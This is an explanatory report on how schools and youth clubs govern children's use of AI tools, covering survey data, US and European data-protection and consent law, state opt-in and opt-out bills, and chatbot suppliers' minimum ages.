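# Rules on children's use of AI tools in schools and youth programmes, and how institutions set them

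## How children meet AI in schools and clubs, and who decides

A teacher or the leader of an after-school science club might want a group of eleven-year-olds to ask a chatbot questions and check its answers against a book. Before the session, she needs to know whether the children are old enough, whether their parents must agree, which chatbot she may use and who has to be in the room. Rules on children's use of AI are meant to answer these questions, but in many schools nobody has answered them, so she has to decide herself.

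Her chatbot is a form of generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or other content on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, such tools have reached children faster than institutions (the schools, school systems, clubs, camps and charities that serve children and set policy) have written rules on their use. The rules are not all changing in the same direction. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reported that the two largest US school systems cut back pupils' use in September 2026, when New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools and Los Angeles announced a moratorium, a ban for a stated period, for all pupils.

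American rules go by grade. Each grade has two usual ages, and the younger is the grade number plus five, so grade 1 is 6 to 7, grade 5 is 10 to 11, grade 8 is 13 to 14 and grade 12 is 17 to 18. Elementary school usually ends with grade 5, middle school covers grades 6 to 8 and high school covers grades 9 to 12. Eleven-year-olds are in grade 5 or 6, so they may be in either elementary or middle school.

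### Five ways a child meets AI

A child can meet AI through a chatbot account, AI features in software the institution already uses, an adult who uses AI to prepare work or process information about the child, lessons about AI that don't involve using it, or the child's own phone. Public debate is mostly about chatbots, but a rule that covers only chatbots does not address the other routes.

Most eleven-year-olds will already have used a chatbot. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children and technology, surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among the 9- to 12-year-olds, 58% had used a chatbot and 81% had used AI of some kind. In the UK, *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, puts AI use among 8- to 17-year-olds at 56%, compared with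 86% for all the American children. The gap may be a poor guide to British habits, because Common Sense Media counted AI summaries in search results as AI and showed children a list of examples first.

In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey from September and October 2025, 54% of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. In spring 2026, 70% of 1,017 teenagers in the same age range said they used AI tools for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026). "AI tools" is a wider category than chatbots, so not all of the difference is growth, though some of it probably is. MeriTalk (2026) reported that RAND, a US research organisation, asked the same homework question in May and December 2025 and found that the share using AI rose from 48% to 62%, with middle and high school pupils accounting for most of the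 increase.

Rules are harder to write for AI built into ordinary software. Google Search now summarises results with generative AI by default, and 75% of the American 9- to 17-year-olds surveyed had used or seen such summaries, more than had used a chatbot (67%). Klein also lists layout suggestions in Canva and PowerPoint, translation for pupils learning English, and programs that read text aloud. Schools supply devices that run this software. In 2026, 90% of US districts had a one-device-per-pupil programme in middle school (K-12 Dive, 2026), and among 9- to 12-year-olds who use AI, 47% told Common Sense Media that they do so on a school computer or tablet.

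Opinions differ on whether a ban can cover these features. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor whom Klein interviewed, doubts that a district can switch off generative AI for whole schools. He thinks that districts which announce bans mostly mean chatbots and tools that write essays or solve sums. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the search summary, but they still see it. Kelly Clancy, who leads the campaign group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, calls the "AI is in everything" objection lazy and argues that bans push companies to remove their worst features. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University also thinks that districts can turn off the most troublesome parts. These positions are closer than they sound, because Lee is talking about every AI feature and Jones only about the worst ones. If Jones is right, a policy that names the features it covers can work.

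Adults often use AI in their work with children, who may never see it. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, in which 85% of teachers had used AI in the 2024–25 school year. Much of that use is preparation, and Britten (2026), in *Study*, mentions lesson plans and assignments. A club leader who asks a chatbot for ten rainy-day games is also preparing, and this seems to pose little risk to children. Pasting in children's names, allergies and behaviour notes to get a camp rota is riskier, because it sends their information to a supplier (the company that makes or runs the tool) even though the children never used the tool.

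Some institutions routinely use AI to process information about children. *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey by the Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), an association of school technology leaders, received 607 responses between January and March 2026. It found that 38% of districts used AI tools that monitor pupils' safety, 9% used facial recognition and 8% used behaviour analysis. A ban on student-facing AI, meaning AI that children use directly, would not stop districts from using any of these tools.

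Lessons about AI need no account, device or data from the child. They aim to teach AI literacy, which means understanding how AI works, where it fails and how to use it responsibly. Even children who use AI freely may benefit from such lessons, because use alone does not seem to teach much. In the Common Sense Media census, only 35% of children knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones, and the share was 37% among those who said they knew "a lot" about AI.

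Educators report lessons about AI far more often than pupils do. In December 2025 and January 2026, nearly 8 in 10 educators told Education Week (2026), a US newspaper for educators, that high schoolers in their district had lessons on what AI is and how to use it responsibly. Of the 13- to 17-year-olds whom Common Sense Media surveyed in spring 2026, 27% said a teacher had ever discussed in class what AI is and how it works. Both groups could be answering honestly, because a district can offer a lesson that most pupils never attend or do not remember. The pupils' answers are the better guide to what has reached them.

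Many children also have their own devices, which school networks do not govern. In the UK, Ofcom found that 56% of 10-year-olds and 83% of 11-year-olds own a smartphone, so ownership jumps at the age of the group in the opening example. In the US, 64% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who use AI do so on a device of their own. Among American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had met a block on a school network or school device, and 59% of those had switched to a personal device to get round it. That is about a quarter of all American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork.

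For 2026–27, New York City Public Schools has separate rules for the different ways AI reaches pupils. It bars software with student-facing generative AI up to grade 8. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or make decisions about a pupil's placement. Children with disabilities may still use the assistive technology they need to take part.

### Who can decide

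Five levels of authority can decide how children use AI in a state school. A legislature passes laws on children's data, on disability and sometimes on AI itself. A ministry of education, or in the US a state education agency, writes regulations under those laws and publishes advice. The school district is the local public body that runs state schools in an area. Its board, usually elected, adopts policies, and its officials choose and approve tools. The head teacher sets rules for the school, and the teacher decides what happens in the lesson. Generally, each level can be stricter than the one above it but cannot permit what the one above forbids.

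Youth organisations have fewer levels of decision-making than schools. A national body may write one rule for all its local groups. The trustees, who are legally responsible for a charity, can adopt a rule for their own group, and the volunteer who runs the session decides anything the rules don't cover. An independent club has no national body. The law still applies to it, but a ministry or district is unlikely to send it a list of approved tools.

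The same child can come under both school and club rules on AI. In New York, community organisations that teach in the school system's buildings during school hours must follow its AI policy. The school system only issues guidance to after-school programmes run under a different city department or under the organisations themselves. An eleven-year-old in grade 6 could therefore be barred from using a chatbot at school at two o'clock but allowed to use one at a club at four, if the club leader reads the guidance differently.

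Where higher levels set no rules, the adult running the class or club decides. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, report a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers from February and March 2026. On one-on-one instruction and tutoring, 69% had no guidance. Teachers who did have guidance on some task mostly said that it neither encouraged nor discouraged AI, which leaves the choice to them. In Common Sense Media's spring survey, 28% of teenagers said the rules vary a lot from teacher to teacher, although 52% said most of their teachers have similar ones.

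People disagree about whether these decisions should be made centrally or locally. Jones supports restrictions but prefers that schools or communities set them, because families in a very large district want different things. The drawbacks of local choice are the patchwork that those 28% describe and that small schools and volunteer-run clubs rarely have anyone who can understand a supplier's contract.

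Children rarely have a formal say. *Young People's Voices* (Children's Law Centre, 2026) is a response by a group of mostly 14- to 17-year-olds to Northern Ireland's draft AI strategy, which does not mention children and was drafted without the group's input. The group was small and its members chose to take part, so their opinions do not represent their whole generation's, but the draft does omit children, as they point out.

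### Law, binding policy and guidance

People use the word "policy" for laws, binding policies and guidance. A law binds the institution, and often the supplier too, and a head teacher or board cannot waive it. A binding policy is a rule that an institution or the body above it adopts for its own staff, volunteers and children. Breaking it can lead to discipline, and whoever adopted it can change it. Guidance is a recommendation that an adult may depart from, though after an accident she should expect to explain why.

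New York's rules include legal duties, binding policy and recommendations. US law requires schools to supply the technology named in a disabled child's Individualized Education Program, a written plan of support, and the city acknowledges that it must do so whatever its AI policy. The city's bans on student-facing generative AI up to grade 8 and on individual screen time up to grade 2 are binding policy. For older children, it recommends no more than 30 minutes of individual screen time a day in grades 3 to 5 and no more than 45 in grades 6 to 8.

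A document's name does not always show how binding it is. In England, for example, schools have a legal duty to take "statutory guidance" into account, so ignoring it is riskier than the word "guidance" suggests.

In a CoSN survey of US school district technology leaders, 65% wanted their state to issue non-binding guidance on AI tools for pupils' learning. No more than 18% wanted formal requirements on any AI topic, partly because leaders feared mandates without funding.

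### How many institutions have a policy

Estimates of how common school AI policies are range from under a fifth to nearly four fifths, depending on who answers and what counts as a policy. Several surveys polled pupils. *Gen Z Sees AI as Part of Their Future* (2026) reports one, which the Walton Family Foundation ran with Gallup. RAND also surveyed pupils, and K-12 Dive reported its findings on school rules.

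| Who answered | When | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| US district technology leaders, 607 responses (CoSN) | January–March 2026 | 79% have AI guidelines, up from 57% a year earlier; 38% have a new policy specific to AI |
| 2,069 US public school teachers (Ash and Senseman) | February–March 2026 | 18% have formal guidance on using AI in their work, 48% only informal, 34% none |
| US students (Walton Family Foundation) | Published April 2026 | 74% say their school has AI rules, up from 51% a year earlier |
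| 1,017 US teenagers aged 13–17 (Common Sense Media) | April–May 2026 | 33% may use AI and understand the rules; 23% say their school bans it; 35% do not know or understand the rules; 9% see no rules |
| US middle and high school pupils, part of a sample of 1,214 people aged 12–29 (K-12 Dive, MeriTalk) | December 2025 | About 1 in 3 report a schoolwide rule on AI for homework |

The highest figure is the least reliable. CoSN emailed its questionnaire to technology leaders, and those who have written AI guidelines may be more likely to respond. Its definition of "guidelines" also includes a line added to an old policy on acceptable computer use, which is the most common form (56% of districts). Gallup's 18% may instead be too low as a measure of rules for children, because it concerns how teachers use AI in their own work. The two pupil surveys that differ most also asked about different things.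 The 74% refers to any rule on AI, and the one in three refers to a schoolwide rule on homework.

Only 1% of districts told CoSN that they ban AI, but a few weeks later 23% of teenagers said their school does. The gap may arise because head teachers can ban what the district allows, or because pupils who keep hitting blocked pages reasonably conclude that AI is off limits. Few teachers find their school's AI policy clear, either. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) takes the 6% from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, which also found that half of schools had no policy.

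Teacher training in AI is spreading slowly. Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, reports national surveys by the EdWeek Research Center in which the share of teachers with no AI training fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 42% in winter 2026. Only 9% had ongoing training. Of 651 teachers surveyed in February and March 2026, 13% were not at all eager to learn about using AI in their teaching and 24% were only slightly eager. At the Connecticut high school Heubeck describes, training began with lesson planning, scheduling and emails to parents, and the principal has found it harder to move on to teaching with AI. A teacher could complete that kind of training without learning how to handle children's own use of AI.

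## What happens to a child's data, and who may consent

Suppose Maya, an eleven-year-old in a science club, types into a chatbot: "I'm Maya from Lincoln Middle School and I have asthma. Why does cold air make me cough?" The chatbot could explain asthma without her name or school, but a company now has both, along with a fact about her health. Whether the company may have this information, and who can consent for her, depends on the kind of account, the country and the institution running the session.

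### The path of one message

Maya's tablet sends the supplier more than the words she types. If she has an account, the supplier already holds a username, an email address and often a date of birth. Her browser also sends an internet address, the type of device and usually a code that identifies the device on the next visit. If she speaks instead of typing, the supplier may receive a recording of her voice.

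The supplier's servers pass the text to the language model, normally with the earlier part of the conversation, while automatic filters check for signs of danger or misuse. Many education apps have no model of their own, so the app's maker sends the message to a larger AI company. Both companies, and often a cloud host, then handle the message. A teacher who chose the app may not know that the second company is involved.

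After the AI tool replies, the supplier keeps a copy of the conversation in Maya's chat history, so she can reopen it, and in logs that its staff use to investigate faults and abuse. Depending on the product, the people who can read the conversation include anyone who gets into her account, a teacher or administrator with a dashboard, and employees or contractors who review flagged conversations.

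A court can also change how long the copy lasts. In May 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted from their own view. The order ran until September and covered consumer accounts, but not ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions.

Training is the hardest step to undo, because deleting a child's message afterwards does not reverse its effect on the model. A supplier that trains a model on conversations adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts such text better. One message barely changes those numbers, but models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. A regulator can order a company to destroy the model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, obtained such an order in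 2022 in its settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app for children.

The type of account makes the biggest difference to how a child's data is handled. A consumer account is an agreement between the supplier and whoever clicked "accept". Its terms have commonly allowed the supplier to train its models on conversations unless the user opts out, and the supplier can change the terms. With an education account, the institution signs a contract and the supplier handles the data on its behalf. These contracts usually rule out advertising and training on pupils' messages, let an administrator decide how long to keep chats, and require the supplier to delete the data when the contract ends.

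The word "education" in a product's name doesn't guarantee any of this, so somebody has to read the contract. A teacher who signs her class up for a free chatbot with her own email address has her class using a consumer account. New York City bars its schools and staff from accepting free software that would normally cost money, which rules out one common way this happens.

### What American law requires of the supplier

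The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 protects children under 13 and binds the supplier, not the school. Before collecting personal information from a child online, the supplier must tell the parents what it collects and get their "verifiable" consent. A court can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation.

Maya's message contains the kind of information that COPPA protects. The FTC staff's guide to the law lists names, photographs, voice recordings and codes used to recognise a device over time as personal information, along with anything else about the child that the supplier links to one of these. Her asthma therefore counts once the supplier stores it with her account, even though she volunteered the details.

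COPPA has large gaps, however. It covers only what a company collects from children, so it does not protect children whose names and allergies a camp leader pastes into a chatbot to make a rota. It also exempts most nonprofits' own websites, but the exemption does not extend to a company's chatbot used by a nonprofit club, because the company is still the operator.

COPPA also leaves a gap for chatbots aimed at the general public. Unless the FTC judges a chatbot to be directed at children, COPPA applies to its supplier only if the supplier actually knows that a user is under 13. The supplier need not ask users' ages, and if it asks in a neutral way, it may rely on a false answer. The FTC has tried to make age checks easier. According to the law firm briefing *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* (Davis Polk, 2026), the FTC said in February 2026 that it would not act against companies that collect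 data without a parent's consent in order to verify age, provided they follow the rest of the rule.

COPPA does not protect teenagers. Congress has been working on broader online safety rules for minors. The House passed a bill in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described a competing Senate measure as an obstacle. A Senate committee advanced its own version in August, and *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill* (Kimery, 2026) reported that differences between the two bills left the outcome uncertain.

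### What the 2025 amendments changed

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the regulations under COPPA. The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and suppliers had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

A supplier may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it was collected, and never indefinitely. It must publish a written policy that states why it collects the data, its business reason for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it. The FTC had already sued Edmodo, an online platform for schools, in 2023, alleging that it kept children's information indefinitely.

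Companies and trade groups asked for exceptions for security, fraud prevention and legal records, and kidSAFE, a certification programme, wanted one for some cloud tools and lifetime subscriptions. The FTC rejected them all, reasoning that a supplier can set a reasonable period for each purpose. But it set no maximum, and a supplier may, for example, keep data for a stated time after a child last used the service. The rule is therefore most useful to schools as a reason to ask suppliers for their deletion timeframe. A supplier that cannot produce one is breaking the law, and the school will find out about a long one, such as five years, before it signs.

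The amendments also changed the rules on disclosing data to third parties, meaning other companies. Unless the disclosure is integral to the service, the supplier must get separate consent for it, and a parent must be able to refuse it while still agreeing to the supplier's own collection and use of the data. The FTC said that disclosing a child's information for advertising, for payment or to train AI is not integral.

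That rule is narrower than a ban on training AI with children's data. If Maya's app relies on another company's model, the app's maker can send her question there to get an answer, because the app would not work otherwise. The maker needs a parent's separate consent before the other company may train on the question. But a supplier that trains its own model on data it has collected is using the data, not disclosing it to another company, so a parent's general consent could cover the training if the supplier's notice described it. Parents who have heard that the FTC now requires separate consent for AI training may think they have refused this training when their general consent allowed it.

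Consent also has to come from a parent, not a child using a parent's email password. The methods on the FTC's list include returning a signed form to the supplier, making a card transaction, calling trained staff and having an identity document checked. The 2025 version added asking questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not answer, matching the parent's face to photo identification, and sending text messages with a follow-up confirmation. Suppliers may use the text method, or a similar one for email, only if they do not disclose the child's information.

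A supplier may record a child's voice without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the child's request and deletes it immediately. This exception would cover a child who asks an anonymous voice assistant why the sky is blue, but not Maya if the supplier kept a transcript with her name in it.

### When a school may consent for parents

Collecting verifiable consent from thirty families for every website would make many lessons impractical. Since 1999, the FTC has therefore allowed schools to authorise data collection on parents' behalf. A supplier that gives the school notice of its data practices may presume that the school's authorisation is based on the parents' consent.

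A school can consent on parents' behalf only if the supplier uses pupils' information solely for the school's benefit, with no other commercial purpose such as building advertising profiles, and lets the school review and delete it. Otherwise, the supplier must seek consent from the parents. FTC staff recommend that the school or district make the decision, not the individual teacher. K-12 Dive reported that, since the amendments, suppliers should also give districts more detail about how they plan to collect and use the data.

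Using pupils' chats to train a chatbot that the supplier sells to everyone looks like another commercial purpose, which a school could not authorise. It is less clear how far the supplier may use the chats to improve the tool that the school itself uses. A school can avoid the question with a contract that forbids any training on them.

The presumption may well be false in a particular school. FTC staff recommend that schools tell parents which services they have approved, but they describe this as good practice, not a duty under COPPA. Maya's parents might therefore never learn that the school had consented for them.

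School consent also has a weaker legal basis than its everyday use suggests. It comes from the FTC's commentary on its 1999 rule and from guidance, and the staff guide does not bind the Commission. In January 2024 the FTC proposed adding a school exception to the regulations. It left the exception out of the 2025 amendments because the Department of Education was planning to revise its own rules on school records, and the two sets of rules might have conflicted. Meanwhile, the FTC said it would keep enforcing COPPA in line with its existing guidance.

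The department's revision has been delayed. *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025), from the higher education technology association EDUCAUSE, gave January 2026 as the target for a proposal. By July 2026, the target given in Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) was September. A school can reasonably rely on the FTC's guidance while it meets the conditions, since the FTC has said it will follow the guidance and COPPA's penalties fall on the supplier. Stretching the guidance to cases it does not describe would be unwise.

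A private club, such as a scout group or coding club, usually cannot consent on parents' behalf. The guidance concerns schools and school districts, and a club has no comparable authority to act for parents on their children's education. The supplier must therefore obtain consent from each parent. The club can hand out and collect the supplier's forms, but its leader cannot sign them for the families. A club that the school itself runs, using tools under the district's contract, is much closer to an ordinary lesson.

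### School records, and New York's stricter contracts

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974 binds schools that receive money from the US Department of Education. It gives parents the right to see their child's education records and generally requires schools to get written consent before disclosing personal details from those records. The most important exception for software lets schools disclose these details to "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest.

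An outside company can count as a school official if it does work that the school would otherwise give to its own staff. The school must have direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records, and the company may use them only for the purpose for which it received them. A consumer chatbot can hardly meet the condition of direct control, because its supplier sets the terms and can change them. This gives a school that wants to put pupils' records into a chatbot a strong legal reason to insist on a contract.

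Maya's own message is probably an education record if the supplier stores it under her name on the school's behalf, but probably not if she typed it into a private account at home. The department's planned revision covers the definition of a record and disclosures to suppliers, so it may settle the question.

FERPA is also weakly enforced. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that parents cannot sue under it, and the ultimate penalty is the loss of federal funds, which the department did not impose on any school in the law's first fifty years.

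New York State puts more of the burden on suppliers. Its Education Law 2-d, as New York City Public Schools explain it, requires every supplier to sign an agreement on how it will handle pupils' information, explain what data it collects and how it protects that data, and meet recognised security standards. The city checks these points before it approves a tool. The state also forbids selling pupils' personal information or using it for marketing, and a supplier must report a breach to the school system within seven days of discovering it.

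Unlike COPPA, the New York law also protects pupils aged 13 and over, and it applies even if parents do nothing. California may go further on the use of student data to train AI. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in March that a California bill, AB 1159, would prohibit this use and had passed one chamber.

### Britain and the European Union

Consent has a smaller role in European law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any organisation that decides why and how to use personal data needs a legal ground, and consent is one of several. It applies to volunteer-run charities as well as technology companies, and covers the data of teenagers as well as young children. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

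A state school usually processes children's data on the legal ground that it is carrying out a public task. Consent is a poor fit because it must be freely given, and a family is hardly free to refuse if the lesson depends on the tool. A youth club can often rely on "legitimate interests", but it must first balance its reasons against the child's interests, to which the law gives particular weight.

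The "age of digital consent" matters only when an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent to process the child's data. The UK sets it at 13. The EU sets it at 16 but lets member states choose a lower age, down to 13. Below that age, a parent must authorise the consent. The age determines only whose consent counts for the data, though club leaders often read it as the age at which a child may use a service.

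Data minimisation is the most practical rule for someone running a session. An organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. For the science club, that could mean accounts under codes instead of names, no photographs, and a clear instruction to children not to type anything about themselves or other people. The instruction matters for details like Maya's asthma, because European law treats health information as a special category that needs an additional legal justification. Stopping children from typing such things is much easier than justifying holding them afterwards.

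An organisation must also write a data protection impact assessment before it does anything likely to put people at high risk. The assessment sets out what data goes where, why the organisation needs it, what could go wrong for the children and how the organisation will reduce those risks. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, requires one for online services offered directly to children. If a high risk remains that the organisation cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before it starts. For a small club using one chatbot with one group, the assessment need not be long. If the club's leader cannot say where the data goes, that is a good reason not to use the chatbot.

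Suppliers in the UK have further duties under the Children's Code, which the regulator has applied since September 2021 to online services that under-18s are likely to use. The code's 15 standards include strict privacy settings by default, minimal data collection and no design tricks that push children to share more. The code does not apply to the youth club. It also does not normally cover a tool that a school provides if the supplier acts only on the school's instructions. The school is then responsible for how the data is used.

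### One child and one chatbot in three settings

Maya could use the same chatbot in an American public school, at an American after-school club or, if her family moved, at an English youth club. The table covers the case where the school has an education contract, both clubs use consumer accounts and the supplier accepts children her age, though many suppliers do not.

| Setting | Who holds the data | Which law applies | Whose consent is needed |
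|---|---|---|---|
| US public school class | The supplier, on the district's behalf | COPPA for the supplier; FERPA for the school; state law such as New York's | The school may consent for the parents if the supplier uses the data only for the school |
| Private US after-school club | The supplier, for its own purposes | COPPA for the supplier; usually not FERPA | Each child's parent, given to the supplier |
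| English youth club | The supplier, for its own purposes; the club, for any names or work it keeps | UK GDPR for both; the Children's Code for the supplier | A parent, if the supplier relies on consent, because Maya is under 13; the club may use another legal ground |

Under the American rules, the school can go ahead without asking Maya's parents but the club cannot, even though she has to attend school and could leave the club at any time. This makes some sense, because the school has a contract that limits what the supplier may do, while the club has only the supplier's standard terms. But that reasoning depends on the school having read its contract. In New York City the class could not take place in 2026–27 anyway, since the moratorium covers grade 6.

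A club can avoid most data and consent problems if only the leader uses the chatbot. She types the group's questions into her own account, leaves out anything about the children and shows the answers on a screen. COPPA's consent rules then do not apply, because no child gives the company anything online. In England, there is little or no personal data about the children to protect. The children do not get to use the chatbot themselves, but they can still check its answers against a book.

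### Opt-out in Oklahoma, opt-in in South Carolina

Some state lawmakers want parents to have a say even where the school could legally consent in their place. Oklahoma chose an opt-out, so a child may use AI tools unless a parent objects. The governor signed the bill in May 2026 and it took effect on 1 July, according to BillSponsor's *Oklahoma Senate Bill 1734* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Ally Seifried, said in the Oklahoma Senate's *Senator Seifried Advances Bill Setting Guardrails for AI in Schools* that "Parents should always have a seat at the table".

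The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) requires every district to write to parents at least once a year, listing each AI tool in use, its supplier and educational purpose, the categories of pupil data collected and how far the district shares the data. A parent may opt a child out of student-facing tools in writing at any time, and the school may not penalise the child academically or withhold core content as a result. Districts must also take reasonable steps to limit the data they share with AI tools.

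The right to opt out covers fewer tools than the letter does. It applies only to those "designed for use by students" as part of an instructional activity. AI software that monitors pupils' safety would therefore have to appear in the letter, but parents could not refuse it under this act. A general-purpose chatbot is a borderline case because it isn't designed specifically for pupils. The act sets no penalty for districts that ignore it and gives parents no right to sue.

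The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 5253* (2026), by contrast, would have barred schools from letting a pupil use AI without a parent's written opt-in consent. Its disclosure list and no-penalty clause are nearly the same as Oklahoma's, but its data protections were stronger. It would have banned commercial advertising and profiling, required data to be deleted within a defined period and let parents sue for damages.

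The bill appears to have died in committee. LegiPlex's *South Carolina 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills*, a legislative database, shows no action after 24 February 2026, when the bill was introduced and referred to committee. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026), from a think tank at Georgetown University, still described it as a proposal in June. The 2025–26 session is over, so supporters would have to reintroduce it.

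The bill also defined AI too broadly, which any future version should fix. Its definition covered any software that performs tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", which could include a spellchecker, a search engine or a maths program that adjusts its questions. Schools would have needed a signed form before a child could do almost anything on a computer. They would probably have sent home one form for everything, and parents would have signed it so that their children could take part in ordinary lessons.

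Opt-in and opt-out differ mainly in what happens when a parent does not reply. No reply counts as agreement under Oklahoma's rule, but would have counted as refusal under South Carolina's. Researchers who need parents' permission for school surveys have long found that far more children take part when silence counts as consent. Opt-in gives a better record of what parents want, but it also excludes children whose parents work nights or cannot read the form, including some who would have agreed.

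### Consent when the rest of the class uses the tool

Suppose Maya's class in Oklahoma uses a chatbot for feedback on draft essays, and her parents opt her out. Of the 30 pupils, 28 have accounts. The law protects her grade and her access to core content, but it does not specify what she should do for the twenty minutes her classmates spend using the chatbot. Her teacher could read her draft, which might well be better than the chatbot's feedback, but a busy teacher might give her a worksheet instead. According to RumbergerKirk's *Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, a Florida bill, S.B. 482, addressed this by requiring schools to provide a comparable alternative activity that meets the same academic requirements.

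Even a good alternative task would not guarantee that her information stays out of the chatbot. If she works with a partner, he may paste their joint paragraph into it, with her name at the top. Her parents' refusal covers her own participation, not what other children type about her. She may also dislike being one of two pupils with a different task and ask her parents to change their minds, which would make their decision about fitting in rather than about data.

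Opting out still means that the supplier has no account in Maya's name, no history of her questions, and far less information about her than about her classmates. It therefore protects her data reasonably well, but it does much less for parents who object to AI in the lesson itself, because their child is still in a room where everyone else is using it.

Parents also need to understand what they are accepting or refusing, and a list of suppliers and data categories helps them only a little. A district has lawyers and can refuse a contract that allows AI training on pupils' data or sets no deletion date, while a parent can only accept or reject terms that others negotiated. Limits that apply to every child, like those in New York's law, therefore probably protect most pupils better than either kind of form. Opt-outs can still put pressure on a district that negotiates badly if it counts them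 and publishes the number, which Oklahoma's act does not require.

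## Age limits and where they come from

A child whose parents have consented may still be too young to use a chatbot, because suppliers set their own minimum ages. As of December 2026, the minimums for the four best-known chatbots range from none to 18. An institution can set a higher minimum age than the supplier does, but admitting younger children than the supplier allows breaks the terms it accepted.

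### What the suppliers allow

Google's Gemini now has no minimum age on a school account. In November 2024, administrators could switch it on only for pupils aged 13 or over, or the age that applied in their country (Google, *Expanding access to the Gemini app for teen students in education*, 2024). Google lifted that limit in June 2025 and promised under-18s stricter content rules, an introduction to AI literacy and an automatic check against Google Search the first time they ask a factual question (Google, *The Gemini app is now available to all education users*, 2025).

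In August 2026 Google added a Gemini tab for pupils of all ages to Google Classroom, the platform many schools use to set and collect work (Google, 2026). Jiang (2026) reported in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that the change caught schools unprepared. But the Gemini app had been open to young children for fourteen months, and the tab appeared only where an administrator had already given pupils access to Gemini or to Gemini Notebook, Google's tool for studying from a set of documents. Some schools had presumably missed the earlier change. Google's guide for administrators suggests that a district without an AI policy consider writing one (Google, 2026).

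Google relies on an age label set by the administrator instead of checking pupils' ages itself, and it treats anyone in a primary or secondary school without an adult label as under 18. A six-year-old and a 17-year-old therefore get the same label. Jiang reports that Common Sense Media tested Gemini in school accounts and found in January that it answered a kindergartner and a high school senior in much the same way on topics such as emotional support. A school that wants to keep Gemini from younger pupils has to put them in a separate group and switch it off there.

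Google plans to change its default setting next year so that its AI tools are off for school pupils until an administrator turns them on, but schools that leave them off will also lose Google Search, according to McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*. Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, describes the same plan as an "on/off" switch. Schools would still have to decide which ages get the tools.

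Microsoft has kept 13 as the minimum age for Copilot. For personal accounts, its terms of use set a higher minimum in some countries, up to 18 (Microsoft, 2025). Users must give their real birthday if Copilot asks for it, but they can also use Copilot without logging in. On school accounts, the administrator marks pupils as "Minor" (generally under 13), "NotAdult" (13 to 17) or "Adult". Pupils marked "Minor" or left unmarked cannot use Copilot, according to *Step 9*, a page of Microsoft's instructions for administrators. At Google, by contrast, unmarked pupils can use whatever the school has switched on.

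The school also has to update pupils' age marks as they turn 13. Grade 7 pupils are 12 or 13, so a teacher could plan a lesson that uses Copilot when half of her class can't open it until they turn 13.

ChatGPT's minimum age is also 13. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which do not apply in the EU or the UK, require users to be at least 13 or the age at which their country lets them consent, and under-18s need a parent's permission. In August, OpenAI released a separate version for 13- to 17-year-olds. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version steers homework questions towards step-by-step help, avoids romantic language and lets parents with linked accounts set quiet hours. OpenAI designed it for use outside the classroom, and it runs on personal accounts, so schools can't manage it.

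OpenAI puts users in the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17, or if its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the signals the software uses, which include the topics users discuss, the times of day they log on and how long the account has existed. An adult whom the software misjudges can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI admits the prediction is imperfect. A more basic problem for clubs and schools is that the software checks whether users are under 18, and OpenAI's explanation of the system includes no step for noticing that a user is under 13. If a ten-year-old claims to be 25 and the software correctly guesses that she is a child, she moves into the teen version and her account stays active.

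Anthropic sets the highest limit. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. New users confirm their age themselves. According to *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables an account if it later detects signs that the user is a minor. The user can recover the account by passing an age check with Yoti, an outside company, using a selfie, an identity document or Yoti's app. Anthropic's school products are for staff. *Getting started with Claude for Teachers* rules out student accounts, and the *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* allow a school to give access only to its own employees.

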